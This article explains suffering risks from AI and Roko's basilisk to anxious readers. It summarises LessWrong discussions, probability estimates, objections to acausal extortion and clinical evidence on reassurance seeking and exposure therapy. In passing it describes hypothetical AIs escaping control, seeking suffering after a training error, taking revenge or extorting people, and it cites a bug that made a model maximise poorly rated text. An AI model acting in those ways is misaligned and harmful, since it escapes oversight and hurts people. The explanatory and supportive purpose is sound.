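# Coping with anxiety about suffering risks (s-risks) from AI

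## What s-risks and Roko's basilisk are, and what frightened readers ask

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of events that would cause suffering on a cosmically significant scale. People who study the long-term effects of advanced artificial intelligence discuss s-risks alongside the better-known risk of human extinction, and the discussion badly frightens some people who come across it. Others are frightened by Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. The basilisk first appeared in 2010 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI founded by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Some readers frightened by these ideas ask for help there.

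Anyone who is thinking about suicide or feels unable to stay safe can talk to someone now by calling or texting 988 in the United States or Canada, or by calling Samaritans free on 116 123 in the UK or Ireland. The international directory Find A Helpline lists local services in other countries.

### S-risks and extinction

David Althaus and Lukas Gloor gave the usual definition of s-risks in 2016: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* adopts it for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works on reducing s-risks, particularly those from AI. The amount of suffering is judged against the whole long-term future, which might hold vastly more sentient beings than Earth does today if civilisation spreads into space or runs minds on computers. So even a disaster that hurt everyone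 now alive would not obviously count as an s-risk.

DiGiovanni sorts s-risks by how the suffering would come about. Incidental s-risks are side effects of somebody pursuing a large goal. Factory farming is the nearest precedent: its purpose is to produce meat, not to cause pain, yet the number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from about 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion in 2020. A future counterpart might be a civilisation that uses digital minds for enormous computations without asking whether those minds can suffer. (Whether digital minds could suffer at all is a disputed question in philosophy.)

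Agential s-risks involve intentional harm. Malevolent or vengeful people might get hold of very powerful technology, or an AI might cause suffering on purpose, perhaps only as a means to some other goal. Natural s-risks arise without any agent causing them. Wild animals suffer on Earth, for example, and similar suffering could occur elsewhere on a larger scale if future civilisations never prioritised intervening.

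S-risks are different from extinction risks, although the two can overlap. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* compares the categories in a small table. An AI that only wipes out humanity is an extinction risk but not an s-risk. An AI that keeps humans as "pets" is neither, because humanity survives and nobody suffers immensely, though humanity loses most of its potential. If suffering fills the universe while humanity survives, that is an s-risk without extinction. The outcome is both if humanity dies out and the AI then simulates alien civilisations whose members suffer. The common phrase "fates worse than extinction" makes it easy to miss that, in this last case, none of the sufferers are human. DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction.

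### Concern for future minds, and fear for oneself

The case for working on s-risks is impartial. DiGiovanni lays it out as three premises, none of which is about what will happen to the reader. The first is that people should try to influence the long-term future, because most of the beings who matter morally may live then and it is feasible to improve their lives. The second is that reducing intense suffering should be among the top priorities in doing so. The third is that the most effective way to reduce it is to steer away from the worst plausible outcomes. Each premise is open to dispute, and DiGiovanni discusses at length the objection that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions so far ahead.

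Most of the frightened posts are about whether the writer will personally suffer. One person who asked for help described the worry as predominantly selfish and said that human extinction did not trouble them much. Another asked only about risks that would directly affect people alive today. The basilisk raises the same personal fear because its supposed targets are the people who have heard of it.

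These are different claims. The personal one also assumes that the sufferers would include people living now, and the reader in particular, which the definition of an s-risk doesn't imply. A researcher can think an outcome very improbable and still work on preventing it because so many beings are at stake, but that number doesn't raise any one reader's chance of harm. So serious people can treat s-risks as a top priority because of their scale without thinking that the reader is in danger.

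Concern for other minds can also cause distress, but of a different kind, and people who feel it don't usually post on the forum asking to be told they are safe.

### How the basilisk is supposed to work

Roko's argument draws on a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how rational agents should choose. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. Under causal decision theory, the most popular theory among specialists, defecting is therefore the rational choice.

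Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. You will both make the same choice, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating looks like the better move even though neither choice causes the other. Yudkowsky had proposed timeless decision theory, which recommends cooperation in cases like this. People call such reasoning acausal because the players coordinate by thinking about each other, without sending any signal.

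According to the encyclopedia article *Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong user called Roko asked on 23 July 2010 whether threats could work the same way. An otherwise benevolent AI would want to exist as early as possible, so it might commit to punishing people who had known about it and had not done enough to bring it about. The mere thought of this would pressure people in the present. This is acausal extortion, a supposed threat between agents who cannot communicate and only reason about each other.

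Roko was criticising Yudkowsky's ideas about what goals a safe AI should have, not giving people a reason to obey, and he concluded that nobody should build an AI that reasons this way. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, other commenters quickly rejected his main points, mainly because an AI that already exists gains nothing by carrying out the punishment.

### What happened on LessWrong

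Roko wrote in his post that one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation Yudkowsky had co-founded, had already worried about the possibility to the point of having terrible nightmares.

Yudkowsky replied with a furious comment, partly in capital letters, calling Roko an idiot and telling readers not to think about distant blackmailers in detail. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for about five years. One reason he gave at the time was that he didn't want the post to give people nightmares. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to attempt the required reasoning would know enough to do it.

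The ban backfired because LessWrong's users could not discuss the argument on their own site, so for several years the main public account of it came from RationalWiki, a wiki critical of the community. RationalWiki's editors inferred from the deletion that people on LessWrong believed the argument. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote in *Slate* that the forum's users were "freaked out" by the basilisk. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* objects that he did not address how many were. Gwern, a long-standing contributor to the forum, estimated that only a few were.

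Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's scenario was correct and that shouting at Roko had been foolish. He had treated the post as a possible information hazard, meaning information that harms the people who learn it. He thought some unknown variant might be dangerous, and since reading about the idea benefited nobody, he saw no reason to leave the post up. As far as he knew, the basilisk did not work and had never harmed anyone in the way Roko described.

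In this episode, a moderator badly applied a very cautious rule to an argument he had already rejected. But the capital letters and the ban make a better story than the explanation, so people repeat them more, and frightened readers tend to hear about them first. Someone who knows only that a prominent thinker about AI panicked and censored an idea will reasonably suspect that there was some truth in it.

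### Three requests for help

The first request is a comment in LessWrong's July 2020 open thread, a monthly page for miscellaneous remarks. The writer had been worrying about a programming error that would make an AI pursue the opposite of what its designers intended, about people who might deliberately build a cruel AI, and about blackmail by AIs. They said they had recently been obsessing and struggling psychologically, as anyone could tell from their earlier posts, and asked whether others had learned to control similar anxieties. When someone advised them to stop doing philosophy and futurism if they could, they replied that they had never wanted to get involved in the subject and had opened an account only to try to talk themselves through the fear.

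Another person asked how likely it was that an AI would torture humanity. They mentioned GPT-4, so they were writing in or after March 2023, when OpenAI released it. They had been stuck on s-risks for more than a month and said their life had turned upside down since they learned of the subject. Reports that chatbots sometimes describe themselves as suffering had added to the worry. A very low probability didn't comfort them, because they felt unable to accept any such risk. They had begun to have suicidal thoughts. They wanted somebody to tell them that the feared outcome was impossible. They asked on LessWrong because they believed no other community could discuss the question rationally, and they later said that the people around them found it hard to understand.

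The third request concerns the basilisk. Its writer seldom posted, and made a separate account because they expected ridicule. They had recently been "spiraling", and on some nights dread kept them awake. Progress in AI had made things worse, because as superintelligence came to seem more plausible, so did the rest of the scenario. They asked how others kept the idea from consuming them, whether recent developments had changed anyone's view of its plausibility, and what an ordinary person with no influence over AI development was supposed to do about any of it. They did not want another debate about whether the argument was valid, since people had already discussed that at length.

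Two of the three writers mainly wanted to know how other people live with the thought. Only the second asked whether the threat is real, and that writer wanted certainty. Another person on the forum, who was worried about acausal extortion, wanted something similar. They had read the standard replies and the replies to those replies, and wanted a single clear reason not to worry that would hold however deeply they had gone into the subject.

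### How often such posts appear

LessWrong's list of posts about s-risks, which runs to April 2026, includes a few questions about how likely such outcomes are: one from August 2022, two from March 2023 and one from 8 February 2025 titled "p(s-risks to contemporary humans)?", where "p" stands for probability. No entry from 2026 is labelled as a question. These questions are a poor guide to how much distress there is. They may overstate it, because some people who ask about probabilities are merely curious, or understate it, because a frightened newcomer may not know that the list exists.

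The best available figure is from Raemon (2023), a moderator, who wrote in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that a new user with worries about the basilisk or something like it turns up "once a month or so". That is roughly a dozen people a year on one forum. The rate may well have changed since 2023, because models have become far more capable and many more people use them. The estimate also leaves out people whose fear is about s-risks in general and anyone who reads and worries without posting. A comment under *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* remarks that these topics seem to attract people who are looking for something to be anxious about, but it gives no number.

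No published survey appears to have measured how many readers of this material become distressed or how long the distress lasts. Some readers clearly don't become distressed. Raemon knows roughly 100 people who take acausal reasoning seriously and aren't worried about extortion. They aren't a random sample, though, because anyone badly upset by the subject would have had good reason to leave.

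## How likely the feared outcomes are, and which reassurances hold up

Nobody can prove that an AI will never cause extreme suffering, so nobody could honestly give the second of those three writers the certainty they wanted. Without that certainty, the fear rests on the argument that because the outcome is possible and its badness is unlimited, even a tiny probability of it should dominate a person's life. The outcome is possible, but that establishes very little, and the rest of the argument has serious problems.

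### Possible, unlimited, overriding

The writer reasoned that anything could happen, because experts disagree about whether humans will control advanced AI and a mind superior to ours is unpredictable. That is a good reason to distrust any confident prediction, including the prediction that the AI will be cruel.

Under the second premise, the harm is infinite, and infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity. A one in two chance of the harm and a one in a trillion chance would then deserve the same response, so evidence about the probability would no longer matter. The calculation also can't guide anyone's choices, because someone can imagine a tiny chance of infinite harm, or infinite good, following from any action.

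If the harm is instead finite but enormous, it matters how fast the probability falls as the imagined harm grows. A scenario 1,000 times worse than another but 10,000 times less likely deserves a tenth as much weight. Pascal's mugging is an argument in which a tiny probability of an enormous harm or benefit dictates what to do. It relies on the probability staying the same as the harm grows. The person making the argument can always name a larger harm, but the listener doesn't have to consider it equally likely.

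Small probabilities of great harm do sometimes justify action. People insure their houses, and researchers work on s-risks. One commenter on the basilisk defended acting on long shots if the reasoning is reliable enough to justify what the action requires. But expected value (the sum of each outcome's value times its probability) is a way of comparing actions. Insurance pays out after a fire, whereas lying awake doesn't make an s-risk any less likely, so by the same calculation that motivates the fear, worrying this way does harm and brings no benefit, however likely or bad the outcome is.

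The probability also falls with every condition the scenario needs. For the feared outcome to reach someone reading about it today, an AI would have to become powerful enough to override everyone else. It would have to escape human control, or cruel people would have to control it. It would have to aim to cause suffering, direct it at people now alive, and keep doing so. If, for illustration, each of these five conditions had a one in ten chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000. Adding details to a story tends to make it feel more believable, even though each one makes it less likely.

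DiGiovanni gives a reason to think the condition about wanting suffering is hard to meet. Most goals an AI could have would leave it indifferent to suffering, so most failures to give it the right goals would not make it want more. The exception is what s-risk researchers call a near miss, where training almost succeeds in making an AI care about preventing suffering, but an error makes it seek suffering instead. This kind of reversal has happened before, though with low stakes. DiGiovanni recounts that OpenAI once tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, and a bug made the model produce as much of it as possible.

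Multiplying the probabilities of the conditions a scenario requires can also make an outcome seem less likely than it is. Splitting a scenario into enough steps can make almost any outcome look impossible, and several different routes can lead to the same kind of outcome, so their probabilities add up. The conditions are a reason to doubt each particular scenario, but they don't reduce the total probability to zero.

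### 5,000 to 1, and 25%

One person who answered the writer tried to settle the matter by comparing expected suffering with expected pleasure. He put the chance of the feared outcome at one in a million, or perhaps one in a billion, and guessed that the worst pain is ten or a hundred times as bad as the best experiences are good. Using the more pessimistic figures, he multiplied one in a million by 100 to get an expected suffering of 0.0001. He put the chance of a very good future at 50%, which made expected pleasure 0.5, or 5,000 times larger.

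All three inputs were guesses. The one-in-a-million figure came from the only route he could think of, in which an AI threatens humanity during a conflict with a more compassionate AI. The threat would have to fail, and the threatening AI would have to win anyway and then carry out the threat even though it no longer mattered. That is a fair argument against this one route. He chose the factor of 100 because people have endured very bad pain for a long time. He chose 50% because people generally want good things for themselves and each other and are trying to build AI accordingly, while the few real sadists have little say.

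The writer thanked him and said it helped, then raised another route to the feared outcome: if the chatbots that say they are suffering really are, they might want revenge. Not knowing whether the models suffer or whether they would want revenge, the writer gave each a 50% chance and multiplied the two to get 25%.

A 50% estimate depends on how the question is worded, even when it is meant as a neutral way to express ignorance. Someone who knew just as little could ask whether a suffering model would want revenge, help, solitude or nothing in particular, and would start from 25% instead. The calculation also stops after two steps. The models would still have to gain power over people, humans would have to fail to stop them, the wish for revenge would have to survive further thought, and the revenge would have to take the form the writer feared. If each of those four steps also had a 50% chance,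 the writer's 25% would fall to less than 2%. That figure is no better founded than the 25%, because both depend on how many steps are included.

The answerer pointed out that people would first have to build an AI that really suffers and then lose control of it. Even then, he thought the AI was more likely to be benevolent than vindictive. He was 99% sure that nobody had yet built an AI that suffers, partly because a prompt can get a model to produce claims of enjoyment as readily as claims of pain. He also expected a superintelligence to notice that individual humans had no part in the decision to build it. This last point is weaker because it assumes that the AI would think about blame the way a fair-minded person does.

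But he conceded that a model trained to predict human text might imitate a human desire for revenge, and he raised his estimate. His wording is ambiguous, but he seems to have settled on less than one in a hundred. DiGiovanni lists the same mechanism and gives the vengeful behaviour of Bing's chatbot as an example. Specialists take the possibility the writer found seriously, but nothing supported the number the writer attached to it.

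The original ratio also no longer held after the concession. By the end, the answerer was treating the good future as about as good as the suffering was bad, so a 50% chance of the good future against a 1% chance of the suffering gives a ratio of 50 to 1. If he had kept his earlier factor of 100, the advantage would have disappeared. The ratio changed too much in one conversation to support either comfort or dread.

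He also described negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad possibilities more attention than good ones. He said evolution favoured worriers because they survived dangerous surroundings more often. This may well explain why a remote bad outcome holds someone's attention while a much more likely good one doesn't, but it isn't evidence of how remote the bad outcome is. The writer had argued that people play down extreme suffering because it is uncomfortable to think about, and both tendencies could exist in different people.

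### What the estimates cover

People who work on s-risks sometimes give numbers far above one in a million, and a frightened reader may take such a number as a forecast of their own future. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* puts the risk at 0.1–10% between the time of writing and shortly after superintelligence arrives. The estimate starts from a roughly 90% chance of a multipolar takeoff, in which several powerful AIs emerge alongside each other. The worry is that a single failure of coordination could then start a war between them. The author guesses that s-risks are 1–10% as likely as such a takeoff, which gives 0.9–9%, and then widens the range. Nothing in the post establishes the 1–10% figure, and the author calls the estimate "quick-and-dirty".

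In an older thread, *Seeking Estimates for P(Hell)*, someone deciding where to donate asked for the probability that an AI would torture many conscious beings. One commenter, a negative utilitarian (someone who prioritizes reducing suffering over increasing happiness), put the chance that an uncontrolled AI would create suffering on a vast scale somewhere at more than one in 10,000. He imagined the suffering taking up a quadrillionth of the AI's computing power, which suggests that the sufferers would be digital minds the AI had created. Another commenter called the scenario vanishingly unlikely, and neither had any data.

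*S-risks*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says, "We don't know how likely s-risks are." The answer depends heavily on the definition. The organisation thinks it very likely that the future will contain some suffering, potentially far more than Earth has seen so far, because there may be so many more individuals. It guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction itself. It adds that the likelihood is hard to know because fewer than 50 people work explicitly on the problem.

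The definition probably also explains an apparent disagreement within CLR. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2017 talk *S-risks*, Max Daniel argued that s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI, while DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. Daniel was discussing the whole category, which is so broad that it would arguably include a thousand copies of present-day Earth, even if most of the lives on them were happy. DiGiovanni also gives two general reasons to expect low probabilities: there is no direct evidence for such events, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. However, technological progress gives powerful agents the means to cause suffering on a larger scale if they ever have a reason to.

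None of these figures is the chance that a particular living person will be harmed. Getting that from an s-risk estimate would require multiplying the estimate by the chance that the victims include people alive today, which none of these sources estimates.

Careful people keep worrying about s-risks partly because the subject is so hard to study. Garfinkel (2022), in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, considers someone who hears of a new threat to human survival and gives it a 10% chance of being real. If that 10% is reasonable, learning the truth has about a 90% chance of making the person less worried. This happens soon if the risk is easy to analyse, but otherwise the person stays roughly as worried as they were at the start. Garfinkel was writing about extinction, but the pattern fits s-risks at least as well, so years of unresolved concern among experts don't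 mean that the evidence has been getting worse.

### Reassurances that depended on the pace of AI

Some of the reassurances offered in 2023 were forecasts. The same answerer wrote that almost everyone now agreed AI would not suddenly gain godlike power, and that the takeoff would be slow enough to see. He advised the writer to wait and see how the next couple of years went, and worry about s-risks again if things started going badly.

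Those couple of years have passed. As of December 2026, no AI has seized control of the world, and capabilities have risen over years rather than overnight, so he was right to that extent. But the rise has been steep. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Those companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so the public sees some of the progress late. This makes "slow enough to see" less comforting than it was in 2023. Advice to worry later also gives an anxious person something to keep checking.

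*Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* treats a slow takeoff as a reason for concern, because it leaves time for several rival AIs to emerge. Several companies do now have models of similar strength, which is consistent with this. But that isn't evidence that rival AIs would lead to an s-risk, which was always the most speculative part of the estimate.

Another person told the writer that language models don't want anything and were only playing the role of someone suffering, which they had learned from fiction. The first claim is now too simple, because models working as agents pursue goals through long tasks. But pursuing a goal is very different from suffering or holding a grudge, so this change adds little support for the 25% figure.

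### Reassurances that depend on disputed philosophy

The 5,000 to 1 calculation assumed that enough happiness can make up for suffering. Many people reject this, and not simply because they are confused or depressed. DiGiovanni describes several versions of suffering-focused ethics. Some give suffering more weight than happiness, so causing more of it is acceptable only in return for a much greater amount of good. Others hold that no amount of good can justify adding to the most intense suffering. A related view, the Asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. Classical utilitarians disagree with all of these views and think very good lives can outweigh a small risk of very bad ones.

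People differ enormously in how much weight they give suffering relative to happiness. *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* gives a personal estimate that it would take about ten years of extreme bliss to make up for one second of extreme suffering, a ratio of roughly 300 million to 1, but notes that this figure changes greatly with the details of the imagined trade.

Another participant in the 2023 thread raised this objection, arguing that suffering becomes harder to offset as it gets more extreme. The answerer replied that evolution has made humans much better at imagining pain than pleasure, and that future technology might change this. The other participant thought that people who had experienced extreme states had evidence that others lacked. Neither persuaded the other, and philosophers haven't settled the question. Anyone with strongly suffering-focused views can fairly say that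 the 5,000 to 1 calculation doesn't apply to them, but giving suffering more moral weight doesn't make it more likely.

Another person replied that the self that seems to persist through time is an illusion, so the suffering of "future you" is no more yours than the suffering of any other future being. The replier had once struggled with the same fear and found this idea very comforting, though not exactly hopeful. The writer was not comforted. They could not see why their future self should be any different from their present one, and said that individuality still felt real even if the brain produces it. This theory of personal identity is respectable but disputed, and even someone who accepts it may not feel any better. If strangers' future suffering matters as much as one's own, a person could end up worrying about all of it.

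### Why the basilisk fails

The objections to Roko's basilisk are much stronger than the replies about s-risks in general, and they don't depend on weighing happiness against suffering. Yudkowsky gave two of them in his 2014 statement, which *Roko's basilisk* reproduces.

Commenters in 2010 had already pointed out that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, since by then it couldn't change whether people had helped. Yudkowsky agreed, but didn't think this argument was conclusive on its own. It relies on causal decision theory, and the theories that recommend cooperating with an exact copy of oneself also cast doubt on the argument.

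His second objection still applies even if one of those theories is right. Players who can't communicate can cooperate only if each knows, in great detail, how the other makes decisions. The AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never carried it out, just as a player in a prisoner's dilemma does best by defecting while the other cooperates. The threat would give someone a reason to comply only if they knew the AI well enough to be sure it wasn't bluffing. Yudkowsky wrote that "nobody on Earth, including me" knows enough to get into that position, even by trying.

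Raemon makes the same point more bluntly in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*: "A human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count." One commenter on the basilisk challenged its believers to work out what promises the commenter had made to past romantic partners. People can't infer this even about another human, whose mind is far more like their own than a superintelligence's would be.

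This also answers the fear of having already thought about the basilisk too much. Some readers of Yudkowsky's 2010 warning against thinking in detail have since wondered whether they had already done so, but no human can reach the level of detail he meant. A commenter on Raemon's post also points out that understanding a decision theory is different from being an agent that runs on it.

Without a reason to single out one AI, a person also can't tell which one to obey. Many different AIs are possible, and each might demand that people build it and not its rivals. One could punish people for helping another, or for giving in to threats at all. Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case he exists, has long faced the same objection, since there are many possible gods and they want different things. The scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* makes the comparison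 in its title.

Finally, a threat is only worth making to someone who might give in, so a person who ignores all such threats removes the reason to make them. Governments refuse to pay ransoms for the same reason. Yudkowsky recommended this policy in the 2010 comment, though he admitted that nobody had yet formally proved it was right. Anyone can adopt it immediately without understanding decision theory.

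A nervous reader may notice that in 2014 Yudkowsky said he had other reasons why the basilisk doesn't work. He held them back in case somebody found a flaw in the ones he had given.

The objection about knowledge is the strongest of these, because it holds whichever decision theory is correct and whatever goals the AI has.

### Wei Dai's reservation

In a comment on Raemon's post, Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, agreed that acausal extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work. But he was worried about what happens once advanced AI exists. He argued that the objection will no longer apply then, since AIs might understand each other far better than humans can understand them. He also thought that humans probably wouldn't solve the philosophical problems involved any time soon without help from superintelligence, so he wanted AIs to be good at philosophy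 as well as aligned with human values.

Raemon also quotes a more optimistic view from the researcher Andrew Critch, who expects any dealings of this kind to involve many parties with shared norms rather than one extorter facing one victim. Raemon says the topic isn't settled. Dai's concern is reasonable for people who study decision theory or design AI systems, but it doesn't support the claim that reading about the basilisk puts anyone in danger.

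Dai said he would only point people towards the problem if he thought they could help solve it. Raemon replied that someone currently distressed about acausal extortion is unlikely to be able to contribute. Raemon compared the situation to wanting to text an ex at two in the morning after a break-up, which is occasionally a good idea, but probably only once the urge has eased.

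## Why more analysis can feed the anxiety, and what helps instead

Many frightened readers already know the objections to the basilisk. Another round of argument is unlikely to help them and may make their fear worse.

### When an inquiry can't end

Rumination is repetitive thinking about a worry that neither resolves it nor leads to action. Clinical researchers often use the word more narrowly, for dwelling on bad feelings and what they mean, and call it worry when the thoughts are about the future. The two overlap so much that *Efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy in treating repetitive negative thinking* (Stenzel, Keller and colleagues, 2025) treats them as forms of one process.

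Reassurance seeking is repeatedly asking or reading for certainty that a feared thing will not happen. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) defines the excessive kind as turning to someone who seems to have threat-relieving information in order to feel more certain of being safe. Patients in the study also used books and the internet, and some sought reassurance indirectly. One, unsure whether the taps were off, would pretend that a tap was doing something odd so that somebody else would look at it. Asking an abstract question about decision theory on a forum can serve the same purpose.

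Searching for certainty about s-risks can look like ordinary research, but it has no natural stopping point because nobody can provide that certainty. Someone deciding where to donate can stop once more reading is unlikely to change the decision, and someone who is merely curious can stop when they get bored. Before opening another page, it's worth asking what answer would be enough, and whether an answer like that has ever been enough before.

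### How the loop works

Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, describes in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* what used to happen when frightened newcomers posted on LessWrong. Other users explained why the threat doesn't work, and the newcomers asked about an edge case that nobody had addressed. In his experience no explanation really satisfied them, because they could always wonder whether they had misunderstood it and were still vulnerable, so they went looking for a better one.

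An explanation often brings brief relief before the next edge case comes to mind. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed 20 patients in the UK. Ten had obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts drive repeated actions or mental rituals, and ten had severe anxiety about their health. Both groups said that any benefit from reassurance soon wore off. One patient would feel relieved after talking to a doctor, then leave the room and think of something else they should have asked. The writer who feared vengeful chatbots did much the same after hearing the 5,000 to 1 calculation.

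The relief makes it tempting to ask again, and treating each doubt as something that needs an answer makes the next doubt feel urgent. Learning more about a confusing subject also turns up more edge cases to worry about. Readers who fear they have already thought about the basilisk in too much detail may go back over those thoughts to check, which adds more detail.

Raemon suggests that anyone who has been distressed for over a week should consider four possible motives. They may be responding proportionately to an important question, or they may just find it interesting. The question may have seemed scary and confusing, and set off an anxiety spiral that now has little to do with finding the answer. Or they may be anxious for some unrelated reason and have latched onto extortion to justify the feeling. He thinks a spiral or an unrelated cause is more likely in someone who is distressed,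 but admits it's hard for the person to tell.

Some people also attribute anxiety about AI risk in general to an unrelated cause. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) summarises a post by Valentine, who argues that much of LessWrong's discussion of AI uses intense thought to cover up bodily and emotional pain. It calls the post controversial, understandably, since someone can be anxious for an unrelated reason and still be right about a risk. But the objections to the basilisk don't depend on anyone's motives, so readers can accept them and also wonder why they keep needing to hear them.

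### Raemon's advice and the replies

Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, decent food and time with friends. For anyone who struggles to exercise, he suggests starting with a ten-minute walk. He also suggests finding something else interesting to think about, so that the repetitive worrying can ease.

He provides a script for people whose friends have been dismissive. It asks a friend to take the problem seriously for a couple of hours, over one or two conversations, with the aim of understanding it well enough to move on. He sets a time limit because friends are often nervous about taking on a problem that never seems to get better. He expects talking in person or by video to work better than text. The aim has a weakness, because someone who needs certainty may never feel they have understood enough, so the time limit should hold even if doubts remain after the second conversation.

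He also expects a therapist to help, though finding a suitable one may take a few attempts. For people who can't manage that yet, he suggests self-help books on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a family of treatments that change unhelpful patterns of thinking and behaviour. If the thoughts are intrusive and persistent, he advises seeing a psychiatrist to check for depression or an anxiety disorder. He guesses, without data, that this matters in more than 30% of cases where the anxiety lasts over a month. Even if that figure is wrong, a check takes little effort compared with enduring months of dread.

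One commenter objected that "moving on" is a way of not taking a question seriously. The commenter thought this was often right, because most people can't do productive research on the subject, but expected frightened readers to be indignant if nobody answered the argument itself. Raemon agreed with much of this. He thinks AI is at least moderately likely to kill everyone this century, and in that case he wants people to take in the information, perhaps grieve, and then do whatever seems right. He didn't know how to tell newcomers, who may find the arguments for extinction and extortion equally bewildering, when they had thought about either for long enough.

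The commenter's answer was that many questions would be hugely important if anyone could make progress on them, but nobody has a way to. On this view, a person stops analyzing because they can't find out more with reasonable effort, even though they still don't know enough. This seems like the best stopping rule in the discussion because people can use it without feeling certain.

Another commenter had been thinking about acausal extortion for about ten months. They recognised the anxiety loop and said it had "literally happened" to them, but after a couple of days of reading pages about it, including Raemon's, they still felt stuck. Raemon had quoted Critch's more optimistic view partly to give anxious readers something calmer to think about, but it scared this reader more. This is only one person's experience, but it shows that someone can understand the loop and still be caught in it.

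According to another reply, a therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade to treat anxiety about it. The therapist would mostly work on the searching, the checking and the need for certainty, which are common in many other fears.

### People who say they recovered

Raemon called his suggestions first guesses. He had never seen anyone go from really worried to not worried, and he asked people who had done so to describe what helped.

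A few people elsewhere on LessWrong say they have recovered. One, a doctoral student in clinical psychology, had recently come out of a period of worrying about s-risks. The student offered to talk to another worried person and to share materials from several kinds of therapy, including CBT, but didn't say what had helped. The replier who found comfort in the idea that the self is an illusion had reasoned their way out, so arguments do sometimes help. Another person reported trying for weeks to shut down every thought about the subject, without success.

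These accounts show that recovery is possible, but not how common it is. They may well make it look rarer than it is, because people who stop worrying have little reason to come back and post.

### Reassurance and exposure

No published trial appears to have tested a treatment for fear of s-risks or the basilisk. The clinical evidence comes from people with other fears. Most of them had a diagnosed disorder, but many readers upset by this subject don't have one.

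The closest match is probably a form of OCD that Abramowitz, Juel and colleagues (2026) describe in *To Be or Not to Be—That Is the Obsession*. People with existential obsessions have persistent, intrusive doubts about unanswerable questions, such as whether reality or free will exists. Abramowitz and colleagues base their treatment recommendations on established models of OCD and call for trials because this form is understudied.

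Intolerance of uncertainty means finding it very hard to live with the possibility of something bad, however unlikely. Therapists address it in OCD and in generalised anxiety disorder, which involves persistent worry about many things. Six of the ten OCD patients told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that they sought reassurance because they needed certainty. Haciomeroglu's questionnaire study of 53 OCD patients, *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* (2020), found that those with worse symptoms paid closer attention when seeking reassurance, and that closer attention was associated with more anxiety. Neither study can show that reassurance keeps the anxiety going, because anxious people also have more reason to seek it.

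Stronger evidence comes from trials of exposure and response prevention. In this treatment, a person faces whatever sets off the fear and resists the ritual that usually relieves it. Somebody afraid of contamination might touch a door handle and not wash. For fear of s-risks, a therapist might start with the thought "I can't be certain this won't happen", and the person would practise not searching or posting about it, or arguing with it. The International OCD Foundation's *To Be Or Not To Be, That Is The Obsession* explains that the aim is to build tolerance of both the anxiety and the uncertainty. A person can also go through the whole forum loop alone, in their head. Sheppard Pratt, an American psychiatric hospital, warns that with existential OCD some ways of challenging the thoughts can lead to even more mental ritual.

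The results are good, but they probably overstate the benefit somewhat. *The Inflating Impact of Waiting-List Controls on Effect Size Estimates* (Laws, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2022) discusses a meta-analysis of 24 studies in which the treatment reduced OCD symptoms by 0.75 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated patient did better than about 77% of the comparison group. But comparing a treatment with a waiting list tends to exaggerate its benefit. *Obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Reid, Fineberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that many trials of psychological treatments were too small and ignored the effects of medication.

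Other studies support this. *A clinical significance analysis of manualised psychological interventions for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Rigby, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) covered 24 randomised trials with 1,667 people. It found an average improvement of 1.28 standard deviations from before to after treatment, compared with 0.30 in the control groups. In *Mechanisms of exposure and response prevention in obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the average symptoms of 110 adults stayed the same until the first exposure session and then fell. Clinical guidelines recommend exposure as a first-line treatment for OCD, as Niczyporuk (2025) notes in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*.

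One LessWrong contributor recommends something similar for fear of the basilisk, which is sitting somewhere quiet for 30 minutes, inviting the fear in, and staying with the physical sensations until they settle. This is sensible for mild fear, but nobody has tested it for this purpose. Someone whose persistent thoughts are disrupting their life should do exposure with a trained clinician.

### Treatments for worry and rumination

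Stenzel and colleagues pooled 55 randomised trials of CBT in 4,970 adults with a range of mental disorders. Compared with control groups, CBT reduced repetitive negative thinking by 0.67 standard deviations, a moderate effect. After a critic argued that they had misclassified some treatments, Stenzel, Keller and colleagues (2026) corrected the figures to 0.87 for treatments aimed specifically at repetitive thinking and 0.48 for more general ones. Earlier meta-analyses found no significant difference between specialised and general treatments, so it isn't clear how much the specialisation matters.

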